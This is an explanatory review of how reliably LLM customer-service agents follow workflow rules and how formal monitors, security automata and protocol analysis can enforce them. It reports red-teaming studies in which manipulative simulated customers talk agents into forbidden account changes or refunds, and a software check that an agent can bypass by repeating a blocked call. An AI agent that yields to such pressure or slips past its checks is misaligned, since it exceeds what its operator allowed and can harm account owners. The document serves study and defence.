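The judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, the software checks alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. The headline figure therefore depends largely on one language model's assessment of what another wrote.

To check the judge, a software engineer reviewed 120 traces from GPT-5.4 mini for whether they followed the process. The judge's verdict matched the engineer's on 106 of them, or 88%. The judge passed ten runs that the engineer failed and failed four that the engineer passed, so it was somewhat too lenient on these traces. If the same holds elsewhere, CXBench may understate how often agents depart from the process.

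The judge may be less accurate on other traces, because Yu and colleagues tested it on the same 120 traces they had used to refine it. All the traces came from one agent, and only one person labelled them. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judge 720 of the runs. It found the right outcome and process in 14.7% of them, compared with 13.9% for the original judge, and the two judges' process verdicts agreed in 92% of cases. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but two models with the same checklist can make the same mistakes.

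The software checks alone rejected 137 of the 582 runs with the right outcome, or 24%. That is far below 80%, but ordinary code found these failures of order, permission and matching fields in the trace, so the figure doesn't depend on trusting a model-based judge. It is above the 8% to 17% in the near-miss audit, which looked only for missing information on a different set of tasks.

### Who presses the button

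In the main CXBench experiment, the surrounding software, or runtime, submitted the agent's drafts. Yu and colleagues compared this default mode with one in which GPT-5.4 had the submission tools and had to obtain the confirmation itself.

GPT-5.4 got both outcome and process right in 20.83% of tasks when the runtime submitted, and in 0.83%, a single task, when the agent did. Most of this gap comes from a benchmark rule that forbids the agent to submit anything directly, which the second mode required it to do. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks that concern submission, the score for agent-submitted runs rose to 18.33%. Chance could easily produce the remaining gap of 2.5 percentage points.

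GPT-5.4 may still have handled confirmation poorly on its own. When the researchers removed only the rule against direct submission, nine of the 120 agent-submitted runs passed. When they also removed the other submission checks, 22 passed. These include whether the customer confirmed before the submission and whether the submitted details matched what she had confirmed, both of which the runtime guarantees. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 additional runs failed either of these two checks, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that guarantee helped.

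The near-equal scores suggest that who controlled the last step did not affect how well the agent followed the rest of the procedure. GPT-5.4 failed at least one other check in most of the tasks it otherwise completed, whether the agent or the runtime submitted the draft.

CXBench also describes the comparison inconsistently. It presents the two modes as the same 120 recorded traces, with neither the agent nor the customer run again, yet the outcome was right in 64.17% of tasks in one mode and 67.50% in the other. That difference would be very unlikely if the traces were identical, so the two modes were probably separate sets of runs on the same tasks.

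### Customers who argue

Most simulated customers cooperate. When customers in SOPBench's first version instead tried to persuade the agent to overlook a constraint, or when the constraints became more complex, pass rates dropped, to as low as 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in health care. Li and colleagues likewise concluded that customers could easily talk the models in the 2025 version out of their procedures.

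*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, an automated test in which a simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. On 20 airline tasks, GPT-4o made the forbidden change in 42.5% of runs when an ordinary simulated customer asked for it, and in 70.0% when the customer was manipulative.

They also added a plain rule to the shop's policy, requiring the agent to authenticate a customer before any sensitive action. This rule is close to the one in the running example. Under manipulation, GPT-4o broke it in 6.7% of runs, and a Qwen model from 2024 broke it in as many as 46.7%. GPT-4o followed this rule far more often than it followed the airline's rules, which suggests that a short, clear requirement is easier for a model to follow. But a company can hardly accept a failure in about one of every 15 manipulation attempts.

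Nakash and colleagues report their results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. The similarly named pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, which fits a company that needs its agent to be right every time. Pass@k fits attacks, because a thief needs the agent to be wrong only once. On the airline tasks, manipulative customers succeeded against GPT-4o 70.0% of the time with one try and 79.2% with two.

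### Will better models close the gap?

There is good evidence that newer models follow written policies more reliably, so these results may become outdated as companies replace the models tested. GPT-5.4 gave way in 20% of attempts on CRAFT's airline tasks, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, although the two studies may not have used the same attacker model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 on ordinary τ²-Bench airline tasks. Of the 24 tasks that called for preventing a forbidden change, it got 23 right in all four tries, again with no safeguard beyond the written policy.

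Rabanser and colleagues found the same trend in τ-bench's conversations. They used a model to check for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. The newest models had far fewer violations than older ones. Wrong amounts were the most common violation throughout, and serious violations were rare.

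None of these experiments tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. CXBench uses GPT-6 Astra only as a judge. The newest models very likely break fewer rules than GPT-5.4, so the published rates are best read as results for models one or more generations old.

The improvement is uneven, though. Rabanser and colleagues studied two years of model releases and found that success rates rose much faster than reliability, while consistency barely changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run. Knowing more ways is usually a strength, but a fixed procedure allows little variation.

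High scores may also overstate how reliable the models are. Keren and colleagues generated new tasks for the three τ²-Bench businesses, with more varied combinations of tools, vaguer and less cooperative customers, and misleading records in the database. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the existing tasks but only between 28% and 61% on the new ones. Because the researchers made the new tasks hard on purpose, the lower scores don't predict how an agent would do with ordinary customers. They also measure failed tasks, not broken rules. But they show that a model near the top of a benchmark can still have many weaknesses on similar tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

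Suppose these weak spots become so rare that a future agent breaks the reset rule in only one of every 10,000 conversations where it applies, a far better rate than any measured so far. Over a million such conversations, the agent would still send 100 reset links to addresses that the account owners had not established. Some would go to honest customers who had lost access to a mailbox. But thieves look for requests that work, and because failures cluster, a thief who finds one can repeat it against other accounts, as the Instagram attackers did thousands of times.

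It would also be hard to confirm that an agent was this reliable. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the simulated requests have to resemble the ones that real customers and thieves will make. Each model had 200 runs in the near-miss audit, and a perfect score on that many runs rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

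Whether 100 failures in a million are too many depends on the rule. A shop can tolerate an agent that occasionally exchanges a T-shirt without waiting for an explicit "yes", because the customer can send the shirt back. Human staff make such mistakes too, though none of these experiments measured how often. For rules like this, a better model may be all a company needs. But if a stranger reads an account owner's private messages, the owner can't undo the loss, and the reset rule is meant to hold in every run, including untested ones.

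## What must a mechanism be able to do to enforce a workflow rule?

Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have studied mechanisms that can make a rule hold in every run. Their results apply to any program whose actions pass through a point where other software can check them, as a customer agent's tool calls do.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's plan for this. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account. Guards and locked doors don't stop that user, so the computer has to limit what each program can do as it runs.

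The plan relies on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check can get past it.
- It must always run. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
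- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The Honeywell 635, a computer of the time, didn't meet the requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was mostly off while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor instead, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. Anderson also warned against relying on teams hired to break in, because if a team finds no flaw, the system's security is still unknown.

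A reference monitor depends on each user's identity, and Anderson left authentication to other parts of the system. Account recovery can't rely on authentication, so the reset rule restricts where the link is sent rather than who may request it.

### Safety and liveness

Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends partly on the kind of rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens.

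They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states *σ*, in which a run that ends repeats its last state forever. A property *P* is the set of runs that satisfy it. If *σ*ᵢ stands for the first *i* states of *σ*, then *P* is a safety property when

for every run *σ* outside *P*, there is an *i* such that *σ*ᵢ*β* is outside *P* for every continuation *β*.

In other words, a violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. *P* is a liveness property when

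for every finite sequence *α*, there is a continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*.

Whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still come.

The reset rule is a safety property because breaking it means sending a link to an address the owner has not established, which no later step can undo. "Every customer who reports a lost account eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because the answer may still arrive, however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A recovery service needs some of each, since an agent could keep the reset rule by never sending a reset link.

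### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of one run and can only halt that run. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead. Whether a run breaks the rule must therefore depend on that run alone. The rule also can't allow a run to break it temporarily and recover later, because the run might stop before it recovers. Finally, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

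In a customer agent, the software would usually refuse one tool call and let the model try something else, rather than end the conversation. Schneider showed that this option doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

A monitor that can only refuse actions can't enforce some customer service rules, such as NIST's requirement to notify the account owner of every recovery. After a reset, it could block every other action until the notice goes out, but it couldn't send the notice. In Schneider's similar example from commerce, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else once a customer has paid, but can't make the seller deliver.

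A monitor can't enforce a required action by refusing other actions, even if the required action has a deadline. "The owner gets a notice within 24 hours" is a safety property, since a violation happens at a definite moment, but refusing actions doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

Rules about what a stranger can learn are difficult to enforce because compliance depends on what the agent would have said in other circumstances, which a single trace doesn't show. For example, whether a reply reveals that someone has an account depends on what the agent would have said if the account didn't exist. The company could enforce a stricter rule, such as one fixed reply for everyone, but that would also block harmless and helpful replies.

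### Holding back and adding steps

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors with more options. A suppression automaton can drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. The researchers judge a monitor by its soundness (the actions it lets out always obey the rule) and its transparency (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule). A monitor that blocks every tool call is sound for the reset rule but not transparent.

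A later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), proved that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions, report to the program that they succeeded, and release them together once the whole series is valid.

This suits steps that belong together. Suppose a company requires a notice to the old email address after every change of address. The run breaks the rule after the change and satisfies it again after the notice. An edit automaton can hold the change until the agent sends the notice, or add the notice itself. A company with a simpler monitor could require the notice *before* the change, which would make the rule a safety property.

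These extra powers don't help much with the reset rule. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to undo the sending. A reset link is sent by email, so the monitor has to decide before it goes out, and for that it only needs the power to refuse.

### The reset rule as a formula

Past-time temporal logic expresses rules about what must already have happened. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu, 2012) uses it for "authentication before resource access", which has much the same form as the reset rule.

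For an account *a* and an address *e*, we can define three events:

- *send*(*a*, *e*): the system sends a reset link for *a* to *e*.
- *est*(*a*, *e*): the authenticated owner of *a* returns a code sent to *e*.
- *rem*(*a*, *e*): someone removes *e* from the account.

The reset rule is then, for every *a* and *e*,

□ ( *send*(*a*, *e*) → [*est*(*a*, *e*), *rem*(*a*, *e*)) ).

The box means "at every step". The bracketed pair is an operator from *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002). [*F*, *G*) is true if *F* has happened and *G* has not happened since. So a link may go out only if the owner has established the address and nobody has removed it since.

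Havelund and Roşu show that software can check such formulas without storing the whole trace. [*F*, *G*) is true now if *G* is not happening now and either *F* is happening now or [*F*, *G*) was true one step ago. For the reset rule, the software needs to store only one yes-or-no value for each pair of account and address, and these values could be kept in a column of the customer database.

That value has to persist between conversations. The owner may have established her address years ago, and a check limited to today's messages and tool calls would have no record of it.

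### The reset rule as an automaton

Schneider writes enforceable rules as security automata, which are state machines that a monitor runs alongside the program. Before each step, the monitor looks for a permitted move from the current state. If there is none, it blocks the step. One of Schneider's examples, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states. The reset rule also needs two for each pair of account and address:

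| Current state | Owner establishes the address | Someone removes the address | System is about to send a link there | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not established | Move to "established" | Stay | No move, so block the link | Stay |
| Established | Stay | Move to "not established" | Stay and send the link | Stay |

Here is the automaton on the two runs from the opening example. In each run, it tracks the address the link would go to.

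| Step | First run: the owner's old address | Second run: the new address |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Established | Not established |
| 1 | A person reports a forgotten password. No change. | A person reports a lost mailbox and gives a new address. No change. |
| 2 | The agent looks up the account. No change. | The agent looks up the account. No change. |
| 3 | The agent requests a reset link. No change. | The agent changes the address on the account. No change. |
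| 4 | The system is about to send the link. The automaton permits it. | The agent requests a reset link. No change. |
| 5 | The owner sets a new password. No change. | The system is about to send the link. The automaton has no move, so the monitor blocks it. |

The agent's request for a link is the same in both runs, so the monitor has to be placed where the system determines the destination, or be able to look up that destination.

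In step 3 of the second run, changing the address on the account doesn't count as establishing it, so the automaton stays in the same state. It would therefore block the Instagram thefts in both Meta's version and the press version, but only if the programmers define *est* correctly and don't count a code returned by just anyone.

Schneider makes the same point about matching a formal rule to the real system. A rule about sending messages works only if the programmers have found every way the system can send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the software. For the reset rule, the routes to find include the website, the staff screens and any like the "separate code path" in Meta's letter.

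The automaton also doesn't protect the owner from losing her old address in step 3. That requires a second rule that only an authenticated owner can change an address. Schneider showed that monitors can be combined, so two running in tandem can enforce both rules. Existing verification tools can also analyse security automata, for example by model checking, which automatically searches all reachable states.

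### Can a written policy serve as a reference monitor?

A written policy doesn't guarantee that every action is checked. The application includes the policy in each call to the model, but nothing forces the model to compare a particular tool call with it. In the near-miss audit, agents changed records without first fetching the information that the rule depended on. The policy also covers only what goes through the model, so it can't stop a link that someone requests on the website. Kang and colleagues prove that even an ideal verifier must run at every point where an agent could first depart from the procedure.

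Customers can also influence the check. They can't edit the policy, but the model reads it together with their messages and with tool results, which may contain text a customer wrote earlier. Schneider requires the monitor to be isolated from the program it monitors, for example by keeping the monitor's state where the program can't write to it. A model following a written policy lacks this isolation, because the process that decides whether a rule applies also takes in the customer's arguments against it. A customer's input can change the reset automaton's state only if it is the correct code from an authenticated owner.

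Kamath and colleagues give an example from the τ-bench shop, whose policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, and was instructed to complain if the agent refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its instructions but still attempted the PayPal refund.

Nobody can verify the check completely, either. The policy may be only a few pages long, but it has no effect until a model interprets it, so the model is part of the mechanism. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models in the same study, has about 32 billion parameters, and Anderson's panel judged even 300,000 instructions too many to verify. Nobody can yet analyse a network of that size well enough to prove that it will follow a given sentence of the policy in every conversation.

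The remaining option is testing. The commercial models in the study, which date from 2025, followed the rules in about 81% of cases on average without safeguards. Even a much higher score wouldn't meet Anderson's third requirement, that analysis and tests cover every case.

Anderson wrote that every commercial system of the time failed this very strict standard, and a large company's back end would probably fail it today. The advantage of code is that programmers can separate the reset check from everything else. The check has two states and a handful of moves, so a person can read it in a minute and test every combination, although it still relies on the database and on whatever authenticates the owner.

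### The confused deputy

A model that breaks its written policy can do little harm if it has no permission to change accounts. A customer agent has that permission, and the danger is that someone else directs how it is used. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Staff had given a compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing data were lost.

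The code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission, and Hardy didn't blame it. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. A list of forbidden file names would have meant updating the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare's rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A written policy that gains a sentence after each incident can grow in much the same way.

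A customer agent also acts with two kinds of authority, the company's, which lets it change any account, and the customer's, which covers only her own. If the agent takes an account name from the conversation and passes it to a tool, it uses the company's authority on an account the customer may not own. According to Meta, the person in the Instagram case supplied an email address, much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name, and the recovery system used its own authority to send a link to that address.

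Hardy's solution is a capability, which both identifies a thing and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and she could give it only capabilities she already had. The resort's booking action in Ozil's example works similarly, taking the customer's ID from a variable that records who passed the identity check.

This is harder in account recovery, where the person hasn't authenticated and so has no authority to pass on. A safer reset tool would accept only an account name and send the link to an address the owner has established, so that nothing the person typed could redirect it.

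### Influence and enforcement

A mechanism enforces a rule if it makes the forbidden step impossible whatever text the model produces, as long as the mechanism's assumptions hold. If it only makes the step less likely, it influences behaviour. A written policy influences the model, and that is often enough for rules whose violations are easy to undo. It also gives the agent instructions for helping customers, which a monitor that only refuses can't do.

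A software check doesn't enforce a rule if the agent can get past it. After each customer message, PolicyGuide, a system built by Kang and colleagues, removes the agent's first unauthorised attempt to change a record and sends the agent guidance. It then lets further attempts through until the customer writes again, so an agent can get past the check by ignoring the guidance and immediately repeating the call. Kang and colleagues say that this version steers the agent and that they don't claim it provides mandatory enforcement.

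Some rules can't be turned into a simple check. A security automaton needs conditions that software can evaluate as true or false at each step, such as "the code matches". "The customer clearly consented" is not such a condition, because a search for the word "yes" would accept "yes, but only if the refund goes to my card" and reject "go ahead". A person or a language model has to judge what the customer meant.

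The company could replace the vague condition with an exact one, such as a click on a button that lists the details of the change. Software can enforce this condition, but a click doesn't prove that the customer read the details. A customer who has already agreed clearly in the chat also has to agree again.

PolicyGuide's verifier, itself a language model, accepts facts and eligibility only from tool results, and takes the customer's choices and consent from her messages. This makes sense because an authenticated customer decides what she wants, but she may be wrong or lying about whether she booked within the last 24 hours, and a stranger may falsely claim to own an account.

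A company can therefore split a consent rule between a model and ordinary code. The model judges whether the customer agreed, and the code blocks the change until the model has recorded that she did. This enforces the order of the steps, but the model may still misread the customer. If the code also checks that she has authenticated and owns the account, such a mistake can affect only her own account.

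## How does formal analysis find flaws in protocols, and has it reached agents?

A monitor blocks a forbidden step when the system is about to take it. Researchers can also search a system's design for forbidden sequences of steps before anyone uses the system. They have long done this for cryptographic protocols, in which computers exchange messages to confirm each other's identity and agree on keys. In 2026, several groups applied the same methods to agents.

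### A protocol that looked secure for 17 years

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users of a network, say Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob with his public key but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it. Alice and Bob each generate a nonce, a random number used in only one run of the protocol.

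The full protocol has seven steps, four of which fetch public keys from a server. The other three do the authentication:

| Message | Encrypted contents | Who can decrypt it | Contents after the 1996 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to Bob | Alice's nonce and name | Bob | The same |
| 2. Bob to Alice | Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce | Alice | Both nonces and Bob's name |
| 3. Alice to Bob | Bob's nonce | Bob | The same |

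When Alice gets her nonce back, it seems she must be talking to Bob, since only he could have decrypted it. After the third message, Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice. The protocol even had a published proof, but the proof was wrong, according to Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*.

Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, first reported the flaw in 1995. Suppose Alice starts a session with an intruder, a dishonest user of the same network. He decrypts her nonce, as she intended, and uses it to start a second session with Bob in her name. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so the intruder can't read it, but he passes it on to her as his own. The reply contains her nonce, as she expects, so she decrypts Bob's nonce and returns it to the intruder. He sends it to Bob, who now believes that Alice has contacted him.

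This is a protocol attack, because each message has the form its recipient expects. Alice couldn't check who wrote the second message. Lowe repaired the protocol by having Bob include his name in the encrypted part, so Alice rejects the message if it reaches her from anyone else.

Bob took the returned nonce as proof that Alice was talking to him, but it proved only that she had decrypted it. A company can make the same mistake with a returned confirmation code during account recovery.

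### An attacker who controls the network

Before searching for such flaws, analysts have to define what an attacker can do. Most use the Dolev-Yao model, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Its attacker controls the network and can intercept, change, replay and invent messages, but can't break the encryption (*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, 2026). In Lowe's version, the intruder is also a legitimate user with his own key, so honest users may choose to contact him.

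*Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) gives a good reason to treat encryption as perfect, even though real encryption is sometimes weak. No protocol could be secure if its encryption were weak, and analysts are looking for attacks that bypass the encryption. The Instagram thefts were of this kind, since no published account of them involves broken encryption.

### How a model checker finds the flaw

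A model checker starts from a precise description of a system. In TLA+, a widely used language for such descriptions, the basic form is

*Init* ∧ □[*Next*].

In a TLA+ specification, every run begins in a state that satisfies *Init*, and each step either satisfies *Next* or changes nothing. The analyst also supplies invariants, which must hold in every state the system can reach. TLA+'s model checker, TLC, explores all of these states. If one of them breaks an invariant, TLC returns a shortest run leading to that state as a counterexample, according to *AgentRFC* (2026).

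Meadows writes in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that most earlier researchers had built special-purpose tools for protocols. In 1996, Lowe instead used FDR, a general model checker that other researchers had applied to databases and puzzles. FDR compares a description of the system with a description of how it should behave, and looks for a trace that the system can produce but the second description forbids.

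Lowe modelled Alice, Bob and the most general intruder he could define, then used FDR to check two requirements. FDR confirmed the first, that Alice accepts a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in it. The second was that Bob accepts a session with Alice only if she has started one with him, but FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob could accept a session that Alice had never requested.

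FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had searched only a system in which Alice and Bob could each take part in one run. More users or more runs might have made an attack possible. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. Without such a proof, a model checker that finds no attack rules out attacks only on systems of the sizes it searched.

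Newer tools can handle any number of runs at once. ProVerif represents a protocol as Horn clauses, according to *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025). These are if-then statements, such as "if the attacker knows a message and a key, the attacker knows the encrypted message". Tamarin uses rules that replace one set of facts with another. Some facts can be used only once, like a one-time authorisation, and others can be reused, like a long-term key. Both tools reason about the rules instead of listing every state, but the search may never finish. When Tamarin does finish, it returns either a proof or an attack. Researchers have used it on protocols including those for 5G and payment cards, according to *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025).

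A proof covers every run of the model under its stated assumptions. If the code people run differs from the model, it may still have a flaw.

### Sound designs with faulty state machines

TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, shows how large that difference can be. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server usually proves its identity. TLS has many modes, each with its own sequence of messages. Researchers had proved several modes secure separately, but a program has to support many of them, and the standard doesn't specify how to combine their state machines.

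*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) explains how combining two correct protocol modes can produce a faulty client. Suppose a client expects messages A and then B in one mode, and C and then D in another. To reuse code, a programmer may let the client accept A or C, followed by B or D. The client then also accepts A followed by D, which neither mode allows. The paper attributes the bugs it reports to "incorrect compositions of individually correct state machines".

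To find such bugs, the researchers took valid message sequences and skipped a message, repeated one, or added one from another mode. A correct program rejects the sequence at the first wrong message. They tested eight TLS libraries, which are code that other programs use for secure connections, and found serious flaws in six.

Java's client software let a server skip most of the handshake, including the switch to encryption. An attacker on the network could therefore pose as any website to a Java program and exchange unencrypted data with it. In Mono, a version of Microsoft's .NET software for other systems, the flaw was in the server. It could request a certificate as proof of identity, but did not require the message that proves the client holds the certificate's secret key. Since certificates are public, anyone could log in as somebody else.

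A third flaw, FREAK, came from modes with deliberately weak keys that US export rules required in the 1990s. Some clients accepted a weak key even in a handshake that should have used a strong one. More than a quarter of secure websites still supported the old modes.

The table gives the results Beurdouche and colleagues reported for seven of the libraries. Not every flagged sequence is a security hole, so someone has to read the code to find out which ones are.

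| Library and side tested | Wrong sequences tried | Flagged | After the researchers reported the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, server | 94 | 46 | Oracle stopped the impersonation attack, but the server still accepted 34 sequences |
| Mono, server | 38 | 34 | Mono released a new TLS implementation |
| CyaSSL, server | 47 | 20 | CyaSSL released a redesigned state machine |
| NSS (used in Firefox), client | 83 | 9 | Mozilla planned a fix |
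| OpenSSL 1.0.1j, server | 94 | 6 | OpenSSL fixed all but one flaw, and the server still accepted two sequences |
| Apple's SecureTransport, client | 83 | 3 | Apple stopped FREAK |
| GnuTLS, server | 94 | 2 | The researchers found only a minor deviation |

The eighth library, miTLS, accepted none of the wrong sequences. Its programmers had written it so that they could prove its state machine correct.

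Also in 2015, de Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, approached the problem without a reference state machine. Their software sent messages to a program in many different orders and worked out a state machine from the replies. They then looked for extra states and extra paths to a working connection. Of nine implementations, three had new security flaws:

- GnuTLS erased its record of the handshake if a certain message arrived in the middle, which undermined the final check for tampering. Version 3.3.9 fixed this.
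- Java's server accepted unencrypted data from a client that had skipped the switch to encryption. Both research groups found this independently, and Oracle released a fix in January 2015.
- OpenSSL could end up with the same keys in both directions. Version 1.0.1k fixed this.

This method can miss a fault that appears only after a long series of messages. It also can't show whether an odd path is dangerous, so de Ruiter and Poll argue that a security protocol shouldn't have any. The nine implementations all had different state machines. De Ruiter and Poll trace this partly to "English prose specifications", which every programmer has to interpret, and recommend that standards include state machines.

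Ten years later, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* that the TLS standard still defined correct behaviour mainly in prose. They extracted 1,304 state machines from live servers, many of which departed from the standard. On 11 domains, an attacker could bypass the check for handshake tampering.

Live servers sometimes gave different answers to the same messages, for example because several machines shared the work. When this happened, Maehren and colleagues repeated the messages seven times and kept the most common answer. Keeping only the most common answer would be a poor way to test a customer agent, because its rare answers may be the ones that break a rule.

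### OAuth and access to accounts

OAuth 2.0 is closer to the work of a customer agent because it controls access to accounts. It lets a user give one application access to her account at another service without revealing her password, and many "log in with" buttons use it. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) analysed the standard in a detailed model of the web that includes browsers and malicious sites. They found four attacks while trying to prove it secure, then proposed fixes and proved that the repaired version met their definitions of security.

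In one of these attacks, the mix-up attack, an application that works with several login services confuses one with another and sends the wrong one a code that grants access to the user's account. The attack works without breaking the encryption, because the application never checks that the reply comes from the service it contacted. Alice lacked nearly the same check in the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

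The problem has since reached AI agents. An agent service may connect to many tools on a user's behalf, including some contributed by the public. The draft standard *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of the mix-up attack. If the service doesn't keep its connections apart, a malicious tool can help an attacker take over the user's account at a legitimate tool. In the main remedy, the service records which connection the user started and stops if the reply belongs to another. Ordinary code makes this comparison without involving the language model.

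Analysts can also work with the people who write a standard. Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele did this in *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*, which covers protocols for high-risk uses such as digital identity. Norway's national health login service and others had begun to adopt the standard before it was complete.

### Agentproof

Researchers can analyse the design of some customer agents in a similar way. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let programmers lay out an agent's work as a graph, where nodes are steps and edges show which steps can follow which. A step may be a call to the language model, a tool call, a choice between branches or a person's approval.

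Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a program that reads this graph from four frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. Agentproof first looks for faults in the graph's structure. In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails, drafts replies and sends them, but the programmer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. Agentproof reports the path that ends at that drafting step. A test would find the fault only if it included a normal email.

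Agentproof also checks whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval. It removes all the human approval steps from the graph and looks for a remaining path from the start to the tool.

Agentproof also accepts temporal rules, such as "the agent never deletes a database table" or "a person reviews each draft before the next one". It converts each rule into an automaton, much like Schneider's, and searches the graph and the automaton together. The search tracks pairs (*v*, *q*), where *v* is a step in the workflow and *q* is a state of the automaton. From each pair, it moves to

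(*u*, *next*(*q*, *event*(*v*))) for every step *u* that can follow *v*.

Here, *event*(*v*) is what happens at step *v*, and *next* gives the automaton's new state. If the search reaches a pair in which the automaton's state means "violated", the path to that pair is a counterexample. A 12-step workflow and a two-state automaton give at most 24 pairs, so the search is very quick. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second even on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

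The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written, each with 5 to 12 steps. It found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. The researchers had included typical defects on purpose, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are in real products. For the temporal rules, they compared the search with 180 random runs, and the search found one violation that the random runs had missed, a draft without a human review.

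A separate set of 27 test cases covers only the first stage, in which Agentproof reads the graph. These cases use stubs, simplified stand-ins for real framework code. Agentproof found every step and connection in them, but it sometimes labelled a human approval step as a call to the model. In LangGraph, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how well it reads the more varied workflows that companies write.

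The rule language also has no operators for the past, which the reset rule needs. This matters for the example rule labelled "Deploy approval", which requires an approval after each software deployment and before the next, so the agent may deploy first and get approval afterwards. The approval check on sensitive tools enforces the correct order, but it accepts only approvals by a person and covers only the current workflow.

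All 15 temporal rules in the study fit the language, but the language's designers also wrote the rules. Agentproof doesn't examine what the model writes, and its results no longer apply if the agent changes its own graph while running.

### Checking the rules and the connections

Other work checks the rules themselves. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that converts a written policy into rules that software applies to tool calls. Before using a rule, the system compares it with the list of tools, without using a language model. In one case, a shop's policy told the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The system had converted this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone, so the agent could never have helped a customer.

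The check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. But it doesn't refer back to the written policy, so it can't detect a workable rule that misstates what the company wanted.

A rule that works may also stop working when someone edits the policy. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for agents' permissions and an analysis that compares a policy before and after a change. Of 67 artificial changes, 22 blocked legitimate work, five gave the agent too much permission, and two did both. The analysis relies on an accurate description of each tool. When a tool's description omitted some of its effects, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

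Several groups study the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. The older methods fit these protocols well because both sides run ordinary software. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) includes a Tamarin analysis of sessions in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The analysis found a run in which the system accepted a request without checking that the sender was authorised. The request belonged to a valid session, but that didn't prove who had sent it.

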